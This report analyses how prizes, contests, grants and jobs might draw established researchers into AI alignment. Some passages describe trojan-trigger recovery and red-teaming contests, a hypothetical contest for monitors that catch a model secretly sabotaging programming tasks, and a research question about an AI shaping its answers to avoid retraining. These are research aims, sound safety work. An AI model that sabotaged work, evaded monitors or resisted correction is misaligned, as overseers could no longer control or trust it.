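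The winners included outsiders to academic alignment research. A team from Exness, an online trading company, won the main detection track by calculating simple statistics from each layer of a network. Other successful teams came from universities, including Indiana University Bloomington and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Radha Poovendran, a professor at the University of Washington, co-authored the paper, probably as a member of a winning team.

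The professors and specialists may already have been working on similar problems. The American government had run its own trojan-detection competition since 2019, and several strong teams built on published methods for finding trojans. The Exness team is a better example of people who might not otherwise have worked on an alignment question, although winning a contest on trojans does not mean they took up alignment research.

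The organisers repeated the contest in 2023 with language models. One task was to recover planted triggers, and another was red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the experience of a team that came first in one of the four tracks and second in another.

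Top teams could reliably produce the planted bad outputs, but nobody recovered the triggers the organisers used. No team scored above 17% on that measure, while random guesses scored about 14% to 16%. Straznickas and colleagues thought the task would be even harder in practice, because contestants had been told which bad outputs to look for and given some of the triggers. This result may be more useful to alignment than the near-perfect scores of 2022, since it revealed a task that capable teams could not do.

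### Contests since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI ran a red-teaming contest for its open-weight gpt-oss model on the data-science competition website Kaggle. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, one of the winners, reports more than 600 submissions and a closing event at which 15 teams presented their work. The teams joined from American, European and Indian time zones. Researchers from leading AI companies volunteered as organisers and judges.

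Entrants described how they had found a weakness, often with code, so this contest combined an essay with an experiment. It drew about three times as many submissions as the ELK contest, although ndurner called the odds of winning slim. It probably benefited from a famous company's name, a popular platform and an aim that anyone who had used a chatbot could understand.

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have also offered $50,000 in prizes for a puzzle about hidden triggers in language models. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge covered a similar subject, but a podcaster and a trading firm can reach people who never look at an academic conference's competition pages.

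### Essays and leaderboards compared

| Contest | What people submitted | Money | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Essays and papers | $60,000 paid | About 100 | 17 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | Written proposals | $274,000 paid | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Datasets | $250,000 offered | 99 | 11, all in the lowest tier |
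| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | Predictions and trained networks | $50,000 offered | 70 teams | Top teams in five tracks |

The numbers of entries are not directly comparable, because a proposal for the ELK contest might have taken one person a weekend, while a team in the Trojan Detection Challenge could work on its method for three months. Even so, the challenge attracted 70 active teams with less than a fifth of the money that the Alignment Research Center paid out, so money was clearly not the only draw.

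Contests in standard ML formats offered rewards that count in an ML career. A co-author of a NeurIPS competition paper can list it when applying for a job, but a prize-winning LessWrong post would mean little to most hiring committees. Everitt and Hutter avoided this problem by entering a paper, which they could publish elsewhere. Leaderboards also give quick feedback, whereas entrants to the ELK contest had to learn the judges' way of arguing and then wait for their opinion.

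The essay contests, however, kept entrants' attention on alignment. To write a serious ELK proposal, an entrant had to think about why a model might deceive its overseers, whereas the Exness team needed to think only about the statistics of neural networks. The Inverse Scaling Prize tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of contest by letting entrants choose the problem and write the dataset. Its organisers thought the winning tasks tested issues of practical importance, but found none that deserved the grand prize. So far, the contests easiest for ML researchers to enter have also required the least thought about alignment.

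Neither format clearly drew established researchers away from other subjects. Hutter won with a paper already under way, and the specialists in the Trojan Detection Challenge worked on a problem that already had its own literature. The essay contests probably drew more people who were new to research, and the Trojan Detection Challenge more people who were skilled in ML but new to alignment. This is an impression based on the published winners, since the organisers did not report entrants' previous fields or how many held academic posts.

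### Did any entrant change field?

Nobody seems to have tracked what entrants in these contests worked on a year or two later, so the evidence is limited to what individuals happened to mention.

Turner's case is the best documented. He worked on side effects in his spare time and then won one of the two $7,500 first prizes in the final round, but he had begun moving into alignment before he won anything. Straznickas and colleagues wrote after the 2023 challenge that they were continuing to investigate related questions. Their contest work therefore led to further research, but the three changed fields only if they had previously worked on something else.

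The ELK contest's largest early award, $20,000, went to a Sam Marks. Three years later, Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a talk at the closing event of the gpt-oss contest. They may be the same person. If so, the prize may have helped bring him into the field, but somebody would have to ask him what he was working on before 2022 and whether he would have entered the field without the prize.

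## What must a prize ask for, and how large must it be?

The Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 in its ELK contest. In the same year, funders were discussing an alignment prize of up to $1 billion. Whether such a prize would bring established researchers into alignment depends partly on whether they stay out because of money, and partly on whether anyone can define what they would have to do to win it.

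### When a prize beats a grant

A prize-giver can wait to see who succeeds, while a grant-maker has to guess in advance. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, adds that the funder need not estimate what the research will cost or choose a method, because innovators know their own costs and methods best.

Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the 2024 count of AI companies' safety papers, set out the case for and against prizes in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026). He argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, since otherwise the funder could simply pay the obvious candidate. A solution should also be much easier to check than to find, as a mathematical proof is. Publicity should be welcome too, because a famous prize attracts more effort than its cash value would justify.

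It is hard to predict who will win, which is a good reason to use prizes for recruitment. A professor new to alignment lacks the trusted recommendations that the MATS interviewees relied on, but she doesn't need them if she wins a well-designed contest.

Prizes also have drawbacks. Entrants may satisfy the letter of a badly written rule without solving the problem. Expert judges can prevent some of this, but judging takes their time, and entrants may learn to write what the judges like. Competitors also have a reason to hide partial results, useful tools and failed approaches, so rival teams repeat one another's work. Delaney suggests smaller awards for teams that share partial results.

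Entrants bear the financial risk as well. Let *P* be the prize, *p* a team's chance of winning, *c* what it expects to spend, and *b* what it gains from taking part even if it loses, such as a publishable paper. A team that is indifferent to risk enters if *pP* + *b* is at least *c*, so the prize has to be at least:

*P* = (*c* − *b*) / *p*

Suppose 20 equally good teams would each spend $100,000 competing for a prize, and one of them is sure to win. If they care only about cash, the prize must be at least $2 million, which is what it would cost to give all 20 a grant. If each team also expects $80,000 worth of publications and reputation, $400,000 is enough. A prize is therefore much cheaper than grants only if entrants want something besides the money. Cautious teams would need a larger prize, and some teams could not raise the $100,000.

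### Evidence on cash and prestige

There is little quantitative evidence on whether prizes cause innovation, partly because it is hard to know what entrants would have done otherwise. A review by the global health team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities found only a weak correlation between the size of a cash prize and its prestige.

Some of the best data comes from the medals and cash that the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded for new farm machines from 1839 to 1939. Between 1856 and 1872, when the society rotated the prizes among types of machine, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents, while doubling the cash was associated with only 1% more. Over the whole century, most tests found no clear link between prizes and patents. The 1856–1872 result is consistent with Everitt's comment that recognition mattered more to him than the AI Alignment Prize's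 money, though it would be unwise to use data on Victorian farm machinery to set the size of an alignment prize.

The evidence for recognition prizes is somewhat stronger. One study of 405 scientific prizes matched each prizewinning topic with others that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics gained 37% more new researchers than the matched topics, and 47% more star scientists. The prizes may not have caused all of this, because judges may have been good at picking topics that were about to grow. Still, the result suggests that an award for finished work can attract established researchers to a subject, perhaps by showing them that working on it is good for a career.

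### DARPA's desert races

Delaney's historical example is a pair of races for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. He credits them with bringing diverse talent into the field. DARPA's own reports mostly support this claim, although DARPA counted newcomers loosely.

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest to drive itself 142 miles through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records 106 applications and 15 qualifiers. The best vehicle got stuck after 7.4 miles, and nobody won. DARPA still declared that it had met its goals, citing, among other things, more than 450 television news segments. It also said that many participants had never worked on autonomous vehicles, but gave no number.

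DARPA doubled the prize for the second race, in October 2005. DARPA (2006) told Congress that 195 teams applied and five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. It counted 160 of the teams as new, meaning that they had not applied in 2004, but some of their members could already have worked on robots for years.

The winning team formed at Stanford in July 2004, a month after DARPA announced the second race, under a professor from the university's AI laboratory. It grew to about 50 people, with sponsors including Volkswagen. The professor and a leading member of the Carnegie Mellon team later founded Google's self-driving car project. Alignment funders want something similar, with an established researcher building a group around a new problem and staying with it. But the professor already worked in AI and robotics, so his change of field was small.

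DARPA also dealt with several of the usual problems with prizes. It told teams the exact route only two hours before the start, so nobody could program a vehicle for that course. It published a technical paper from each team, which limited secrecy. It also barred teams from charging expenses to government contracts, which left them to find sponsors.

DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 race, in addition to the $2 million prize. As Challenge Works points out, a funder pays the prize only if someone succeeds, but the funder pays for the contest either way. An alignment contest would not need control vehicles or radio towers, but somebody would still have to build the test and check the entries.

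### The estimate for a billion-dollar prize

Rethink Priorities' longtermism team considered a very large alignment prize in early autumn 2022. The author, who had no experience with prizes, spent about 16 hours on the research and warned that it probably contained mistakes. The estimate still shows what a funder would have to believe to fund such a prize.

The baseline is the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. Rethink Priorities took another organisation's guess that people had spent a million hours on one of them, known as P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven. The cost of an hour of alignment research is then:

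cost per hour = prize / (7 million × appeal relative to the Millennium Prizes)

The author guessed that a reasonably successful contest would have a relative appeal of one fortieth, equivalent to half the attention the Millennium Prizes attract in a year. He gave a 5% chance that the appeal would be one quarter.

| Relative appeal | Hours of research | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
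|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 175,000 | About $5,700 | About $570 |
| 1/4 | 1,750,000 | About $570 | About $57 |

The last column assumes that the smaller prize attracts as much work. If it attracted only 80% as much, the two figures would be about $710 and $71. The author expected little difference between $100 million and $1 billion, and later wrote that the prize should be between $10 million and $100 million. He also estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety by then, so 175,000 hours would have added about 6%.

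The funder chooses the size of the prize, but every other input to the cost is a guess. Relative appeal affects the estimate most, because it has no obvious lower limit. If it were one four-hundredth, even the $100 million prize would cost about $5,700 an hour.

A deeper problem with the baseline is that the million hours are an estimate of all the time spent on P versus NP, including by the many people who would have worked on it without a prize. By the same arithmetic, the Millennium Prizes cost $1 per hour of work, so cash can hardly explain most of the effort. Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, told the author that these prizes benefit greatly from their standing among mathematicians. The author agreed that this lowered his estimate somewhat, but did not recalculate it.

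The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it counts the full prize as spent even if nobody wins. If a $100 million prize had a one in ten chance of being won, the expected cost at the middle estimate would be $57 an hour plus the running costs. But an unclaimed prize might make a young field look unserious, which Rethink Priorities counted as a drawback.

With hindsight, the author thought existing alignment and ML contests would be a better baseline. If each of the 197 ELK proposals took 16 hours, that contest paid about $87 an hour for about 3,200 hours of work. A larger prize would need about 11,000 entries of that length to reach 175,000 hours. For comparison, the associate professor who earns about $185,500 with summer pay costs $93 an hour if she works 2,000 hours a year, and she would work full-time. The author's colleague Marie Buhl doubted that cash would attract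 the best people anyway, since established computer scientists probably already earn well and would give up a lot by leaving their current work.

### The missing question

The main obstacle Rethink Priorities identified was the lack of a suitable question to offer a prize for. The question would have to be important enough to justify the prize and hard enough that nobody would have solved it soon without the prize. Outsiders would have to be able to work on it without adopting an unusual worldview or guessing at other researchers' unstated intuitions. Entrants would also need to know what counts as a solution. Mark Xu, who helped run the ELK contest, advised against a standard that amounts to five alignment researchers liking the proposal.

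Most candidates fail at least one of these tests. The Future Fund suggested a prize for near-perfect resistance to adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier, without losing ordinary accuracy. Outsiders could work on this and a computer could score it, but a solution might do little for alignment, and robustness researchers could enter without changing what they do. Eliciting latent knowledge is much more central to alignment, but the judges of its prize had to argue about each proposal.

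Zhang advised waiting until a well-cited paper has formalised a topic before offering a massive prize for it. In the Center for AI Safety's earlier contests, participation had depended heavily on whether a topic belonged to mainstream research. The advice is sensible for filling a contest, but researchers are already working on a topic by the time a paper on it is well cited, so a prize will probably attract fewer people who would not otherwise have worked on it. A funder could pay for the formalising paper first and offer the prize a year or two later.

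Rethink Priorities proposed three checks before launching a prize: nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, a survey of the intended entrants should be broadly favourable, and someone very sceptical of alignment prizes should try to find faults in it. The first check may be too strict for a field that disagrees about its basic problems. The survey would be cheap and would help with recruitment even if the prize never went ahead. Another adviser preferred several $10 million contests to one of $100 million, because ML researchers, mathematicians and philosophers would want different questions.

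### The debate in 2026

Delaney thinks prizes suit some technical areas much better than others. He is most hopeful about hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips, such as devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones, because engineers can specify what the hardware must do. Solutions to some interpretability problems are also easy to check, but the field might move on within a year and make a prize irrelevant. AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, falls somewhere between hardware and alignment.

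Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical specification of a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it. A funder could instead promise billions of dollars if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed, with great certainty, that somebody had solved alignment. Delaney does not favour this as the main approach, because he expects progress to come in many small steps. He also considers regular best-paper awards at top conferences, perhaps only for work done outside the leading AI companies, but worries that they would take up too much of the judges' time. Many researchers seem to follow recognition prizes into a topic, so these awards may deserve more attention than he gives them.

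Delaney also argues that a funder whose investments are growing quickly should pay later, which could more than double the value of its money. One reader pointed out that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, an entrant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. Another reader wanted to avoid specifications altogether. Ten juries, one a year, would each award $10 million for whatever had most helped AI go well in 2027. Ten more would do the same for work done in 2028, and so on for ten years of work, at a total cost of $1 billion. This would reward work that only later proves important, but a professor could not plan her next grant around it.

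Delaney posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as OscarD. In August, a commenter called Austin replied that he thought people who like prizes underestimate how much work it takes to find entrants, for example by approaching them directly, making it easy to take part and giving quick feedback. A large pot of money was unimportant in his view. He said a blog's book-review contest had been very good at finding talented writers, while Open Philanthropy's highly paid contests for new causes and criticism had been less good. He liked the idea of a Nobel Prize for AI safety, with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help create prestige.

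Opinions of the same contests can differ widely. Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, was generally sceptical of prizes, but he thought the contests on causes and criticism were going well at the time. Neither he nor Austin gave figures. Austin's point about finding entrants is more useful to recruiters, since the Trojan Detection Challenge also attracted many teams while offering little money. Leong's reply matters most for a new prize, which has no past winners to make it famous.

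### A worked example

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a weak model can catch a stronger one that secretly sabotages its work. Delaney suggests a similar contest for AI control, and the question is also about scalable oversight. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The goal is a monitor, built on a specified small open-weight model, that catches at least 95% of sabotaged programming tasks and raises a false alarm on at most one honest task in 1,000. The limit on false alarms has to be strict because sabotage would probably be rare. If an agent sabotaged 100 tasks out of 100,000, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 95 genuine ones, and people would soon ignore it. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about half the alarms would be genuine.

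For the test, three independent teams train ten saboteurs by different methods. Entrants practise on four of them, and the organisers keep the other six secret, as DARPA did with its route. Each secret saboteur sabotages 100 tasks, and a monitor must catch at least 95 of the 100 from each, so a monitor that fails completely against one saboteur cannot pass on a good average. A monitor with a true catch rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing against any one saboteur, but almost no chance of passing against all six. One with a true catch rate of 98% would pass against all six about nine times in ten.

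A program calculates the scores. Three judges from outside the competing groups rule only on cheating and publish their reasons. Before the organisers pay the grand prize, a separate team spends a month training a new saboteur to evade the leading monitor. The monitor must still catch 80% of the new saboteur's sabotage.

The grand prize is $1 million. Twenty teams receive $20,000 each at the start, four receive $50,000 each after six months if they publish their code, and ten receive $10,000 each for a careful account of an approach that failed. The awards total $1.7 million before running costs. If a team spends $60,000, receives $20,000 at the start and values the resulting paper at $20,000, it needs another $20,000 in expected winnings to break even. With 20 equally good teams and a 40% chance that anybody wins, each team's expected winnings from the grand prize are $20,000, and the $50,000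 and $10,000 awards make entering worthwhile.

Anyone may enter except the people who build the test and their colleagues, but employees of leading AI companies cannot take the cash. The starting money goes only to teams whose leader has published in ML but never on safety. All entrants state at registration what they would otherwise work on, and two years later the funder asks what they are working on.

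| Rule | How an entrant could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor must recognise sabotage | Detect traces of the training that produced the saboteurs | Give some honest models similar training |
| The final saboteurs are secret | Submit many slightly different monitors and keep the luckiest | Allow one attempt on the final test |
| The monitor must use a small model | Send the tasks to a larger model elsewhere | Run every monitor offline on the organisers' computers |
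| Starting money is for newcomers | Put a newcomer's name on an alignment group's project | Pay half only after the leader has presented the work |
| Failed approaches can earn an award | Submit ideas that nobody expected to work | Ask for a written prediction before the experiment |

The first weakness is the most serious, and it also affects *Poser*, since both tests rely on models that people trained to misbehave. Entrants could also leave much of the work to AI agents, which Chen and colleagues found were good at raising scores of this kind. The funder would then get a better monitor but might not recruit anybody. If recruitment is the main aim, the $1 million might do more as seed funding for another 50 teams.

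## Do grants, jobs and compute move researchers better than prizes?

Grants probably bring more established researchers into alignment than prizes do, at least when the funder offers questions already in their field. The best evidence comes from the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant fund, which attracted more than 800 applications in its first round. A job can change more of a person's work, but the person has to give up more to take it, and the job depends on the employer's plans. Some people have proposed paying the world's most gifted mathematicians millions of dollars to work on alignment, but nobody seems to have tried it properly.

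### What each kind of support removes

A grant pays for people's time. For the associate professor in the earlier example, it could fund the first student she puts on alignment and would also count towards her promotion, whereas a prize would do neither unless she won.

Computing credits are more narrowly useful. They help research groups whose experiments cost more than their departments can pay, but not theorists or researchers who need to study the internals of a closed model.

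A researcher who takes an alignment job no longer has to apply for grants or, usually, teach, and she gains colleagues who know which alignment ideas have already failed. But she gives up her university post and often her students. Taking a grant is much easier to reverse, which makes it easier to accept but also makes it easier to leave alignment research when the money runs out.

### Earlier grants

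The Future of Life Institute's first grant round, in 2015, gave about $7 million to 37 projects, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy followed its 2021 call for proposals with a larger one in 2025, when it expected to spend about $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. Applicants could start with a 300-word expression of interest, which a professor could write in an afternoon.

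OpenAI was more explicit about wanting newcomers. In December 2023, it opened Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme according to EA Crux Project's *Technical AI Safety Research*. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI told applicants they needed no experience in alignment.

None of these figures shows how many recipients stayed in the field. A safety paper published during a grant shows only that the recipient did what the funder paid for. To measure retention, a funder would have to look at what recipients worked on after the grant ended and compare it with the work of applicants it had narrowly rejected.

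Some grants for AI safety also have little to do with alignment. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most of the projects concern biological threats, cyberattacks or evaluating AI agents. Only four recipients are universities, and several of the others, such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, already specialised in AI safety. The fund may have paid for useful research, but it did little to bring professors into alignment.

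### An agenda for people outside the field

The Alignment Project began with a plan that UK AISI's alignment team described in May 2025. The team would sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, with gaps where nobody yet had the necessary theory or evidence. It expected that it could restate many of these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, then pay experts who did not yet work on alignment to solve them.

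Its main example is debate, a way to train AI systems by having them argue against each other in a game that honest answers should win. One difficulty is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponentially longer to find. If each claim in an argument rests on two further claims, there are about a billion claims thirty levels down, and only one of them has to be false. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, have long worked on similar questions about provers and verifiers.

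The team thought there were already enough problems to occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment, but it admitted that many problems on its own list were "not concrete enough to work on yet". Both claims could be true, since the theoretical problems were better developed than some of the others. Still, a professor who chose one of the vaguer problems could have spent months defining it.

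For the fund itself, AISI arranged its questions by academic discipline. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, it advises readers to go straight to their own subject instead of reading the whole agenda. It told alignment researchers separately that it had deliberately chosen areas UK AISI thought the AI safety community underrated. Four of the disciplines show how this works:

| Discipline | The kind of question AISI asks |
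|---|---|
| Computational complexity theory | When can people or weaker AI systems reliably supervise a stronger one? |
| Economic theory and game theory | How should people set incentives for an AI agent whose possible actions they can't list? |
| Learning theory | Why might a model that did well in training act unsafely in a different setting? |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | How can anyone score behaviour that people can't efficiently check? |

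UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* shows what an outsider gets from such a page. Economists have a well-known result about an employer who does not know everything an employee could do. In that situation, the best contract is linear, meaning that the employee receives a fixed share of whatever they produce:

pay = *α* × output

Here *α* is the employee's share. The result holds roughly because an employee paid this way gains only when the employer does too, even from actions the employer never thought of. But it assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer. An advanced AI agent might be able to sabotage the company, so AISI asks economists to find the best arrangement when that assumption fails and every reduction in the chance of harm also makes the agent less useful.

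Another question concerns advisers who choose what to reveal. Economists usually treat an adviser's preferences as fixed, but developers can change an AI system's preferences by training it further. A system that knew this might choose its answers to avoid being changed. An economist can recognise the familiar model, see which assumption has changed and start work. AISI lists a few papers for each question, so a newcomer does not have to read the whole alignment literature first.

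This answers the complaint that alignment is too vague better than a general list of problems does, because AISI has already translated some of alignment into more specific problems. That may not be possible for every part. One reader of the May 2025 agenda did not expect debate to succeed, but thought the smaller problems would be useful anyway. He was more worried that properly defining ideas such as "systematic human error" might turn out to be as large a problem as alignment itself. A mathematician could then prove a theorem about a convenient definition that left out the difficult part.

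AISI also looked for outsiders. In August 2025, one of its staff invited users of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to an alignment event. According to Lean Zulip's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), when one user asked, "Why complexity theory?", AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, replied 35 minutes later with a link to the agenda. Cold emails to conference authors rarely offer access to someone so senior.

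### Who applied and who won

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, including money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It also included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applications closed six weeks after the fund opened.

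UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Less than 7.5% of applications therefore won a grant. By then, new partners had brought total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

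By comparison, Arkose held 311 calls in about 18 months and the ELK contest received 197 proposals. The Alignment Project's applicants also had to set out a problem, a timetable and a budget, which is a stronger sign of interest than agreeing to a call. But the grants were worth up to £1 million, so researchers who mainly wanted funding had good reason to spend a few days describing almost any AI research as alignment.

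AISI did not report how many of the 60 project leaders were new to alignment. It described three projects to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero already worked on AI safety, and Bengio is on the fund's advisory board.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economics professors, are studying incentives and information in the control of AI systems. One of their questions is how people could use the fact that developers can make an AI system forget.
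- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what a model will learn. Silverstein helped develop the method.

The economists are the best evidence for AISI's approach. Its economics page cites earlier work by Bergemann and Morris on two of the topics, and both later received grants. Even if AISI approached them directly, two senior professors agreed to apply their own methods to alignment without leaving their universities. It is unclear how much of their time the project will take.

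The Stanford project is harder to classify. Part of it tests whether the method works at a larger scale and whether a change to the model's design speeds up training, which would be worth knowing even without any interest in safety. The researchers will also test whether they can steer training away from misaligned solutions, which would be new alignment work. If the project ran out of time after the first part, AISI would have paid for a better way to train models.

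AISI has published the full list of awardees, so someone could estimate the share of newcomers fairly easily by checking whether each project leader had written alignment papers before July 2025. The three projects AISI chose to describe are too few to give a reliable estimate, and AISI probably chose them partly for the famous names attached to them.

### Does the fund prevent relabelling?

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the research areas and those who had never considered the topic. However, applicants also had to list up to five earlier outputs relevant to their proposal, and AISI judged whether the team had the expertise and track record to deliver. An economist could satisfy this with economics papers, but someone whose earlier work was less obviously related to the proposal would have had more difficulty.

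Applicants first described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words. AISI then gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal before a separate panel assessed it. For newcomers, this help resembles the supervision that the MATS interviewees said was scarce. It also gives the funder time to find out whether a team has thought about alignment or has only relabelled an old project.

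After the award, AISI can provide an alignment expert for the team to discuss ideas with. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. In the earlier formula, the adviser lowers the cost of changing topic (*C*) and the monthly reports raise the chance of catching unchanged work (*p*), and a funder needs both. The reports might still not reveal relabelling if the original milestones described old work, so the month before the award probably matters more. Payment in arrears is easier for a rich university than for a small nonprofit, although AISI allows exceptions.

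The first-stage form did not ask what applicants would work on without the grant. AISI comes closer to asking this in its smaller Challenge Fund, where it requests research that would not otherwise happen, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. That fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, but covers AI security in general, including misuse and cyberattacks.

In February 2026, the government said the Alignment Project would open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty matters for recruitment because doctoral students need several years of support. A professor who began to move her group into alignment after the first round can't assume that the same fund will pay for her next student, and the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants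 don't know when they can try again.

### What the same money buys as grants or prizes

In the same document, AISI says it awarded over £27 million, but the February announcements describe that sum as the amount available. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. If each grant pays two people to work full-time for two years, at 2,000 hours a year each, the fund would buy 480,000 hours of research at about £56 an hour.

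Rethink Priorities' middle guess was that a $100 million prize would attract 175,000 hours of work, at about $570 an hour. Even if three quarters of the hours funded by AISI would have gone to similar work without its grants, the grants would still have bought 120,000 additional hours at £225 each. The comparison is rough because both figures for hours are assumptions and the prize estimate probably includes people who would have worked on the problem anyway. A prize that nobody won would also cost much less. Still, the grants look better for recruitment unless a prize is prestigious enough to attract far more effort than the money alone would.

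AISI turned down more than 90% of its grant applicants, and some of them may have had better ideas than those it funded. A prize with an objective test would have given them all a chance. Grants are the better way to get someone to start on alignment, but a prize may be better at finding a solution that no reviewer expected.

The computing credits probably mattered less than the cash. Divided equally, the £5 million in credits would give each project about £83,000, far more than the $1,000 per paper that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought computational work cost. Economists and complexity theorists may need almost no credits, but the Stanford group has to train models at a meaningful scale and might not be able to run its experiment without them.

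### Jobs and the end of Superalignment

OpenAI made the most prominent attempt to hire outsiders. In July 2023, it announced the Superalignment team, which would work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said it wanted excellent ML researchers even if they had never worked on alignment, and promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. Recruits would get a salary, colleagues, computing power and access to the newest models, so the offer addressed several barriers at once.

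OpenAI dissolved the team in mid-2024, about a year after announcing it. Some members may have continued similar alignment work elsewhere in the company or at its competitors. But a professor who leaves a permanent university post for such a job takes a risk, because the employer can change its priorities much faster than she can find another permanent post. If she takes a grant instead and the funder loses interest, she still has her job and her students.

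A leave of absence reduces that risk. She can spend a year at a company or institute, learn the subject from experts and return to her university with a new research topic. The employer gets less of her time, but it can recruit people who would refuse to resign from their university jobs.

UK AISI also hires senior researchers. It says its more than 100 technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and that it offers them computing resources and priority access to top models. In 2025, it advertised for a manager for a team of complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and ML scientists. The manager's duties included finding particular people the institute wanted, "often world-leading experts in their domain".

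A more recent advert, for a team that studies how to make models more transparent, asked for either safety expertise or broader experience of research on frontier language models. UK AISI therefore does not require a background in alignment for every technical job, which matters because the MATS interviews showed that safety organisations often prefer people they have already worked with. The adverts show only whom AISI was willing to consider, and some of its recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had probably worked on safety before they arrived.

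A company job is still the strongest offer for an established researcher who wants to study the internals of the newest models. Its advantages are much smaller for a theorist, who may prefer a grant that lets her stay where she is.

### Paying the most gifted people directly

The boldest proposal is to offer a fortune to the most able people in the world, whatever their field. The usual example is Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested $5 million for a year of work, enough to pay the associate professor in the earlier example for about 27 years.

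Colbourn proposed that leading alignment researchers pick a "dream team" of people unlikely to work on the problem otherwise. The recruits would first attend a two-week retreat, with one week for reading and one for meeting alignment researchers. Those who became interested could then take a longer sabbatical, and their universities could receive a donation for granting it. Colbourn thought the recruits would need little supervision and might see something specialists had missed.

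Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised two objections, the first about motivation. In a comment quoted by the LessWrong user P., he said his institute would gladly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on alignment. But whenever he asked about making such an offer, his advisers told him that nobody can pay people of that ability to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that people had already "extensively verified" that it did not work particularly well for university professors. He did not say in the comment how many professors had received offers, how much they were offered or what happened.

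Yudkowsky's second objection, which would apply even if Tao said yes, was that people with outstanding records in other fields usually earned them where it was easy to tell good results from bad ones. He doubted that they would recognise the real difficulties in alignment, and thought funders could not judge their work. Colbourn accepted that this might be true but wanted someone to test it.

Colbourn and others offered three counterexamples to the first objection. Abhinav Kumar, a mathematician who had worked on sphere packing, left a post at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. Scott Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, agreed to spend a year working on alignment at OpenAI after readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to do so and the company made him a serious offer.

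The examples offer limited support for the proposal. Kumar's move shows that a strong mathematician may leave academia for a well-paid job, but not that money was his reason. Huawei's recruits kept working on subjects very close to their earlier research, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim. Aaronson did change topic, but he had known about alignment for years and had said he would need an interesting technical problem. His case suggests that recruiters should ask people directly and find a problem that suits them, but it provides little evidence about whether $5 million would persuade someone who was not interested.

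The public record of the attempt to recruit Tao seems to stop at the planning stage. In 2022, P. drafted an email to him and asked LessWrong readers for comments. One reader found it pushy, because Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's opinion about what was urgent. Another warned that each clumsy message would make the next one less likely to succeed. P. then learned that somebody better placed intended to contact Tao, and left it to them. A reader later asked what had happened, but nobody in the discussion reported a result.

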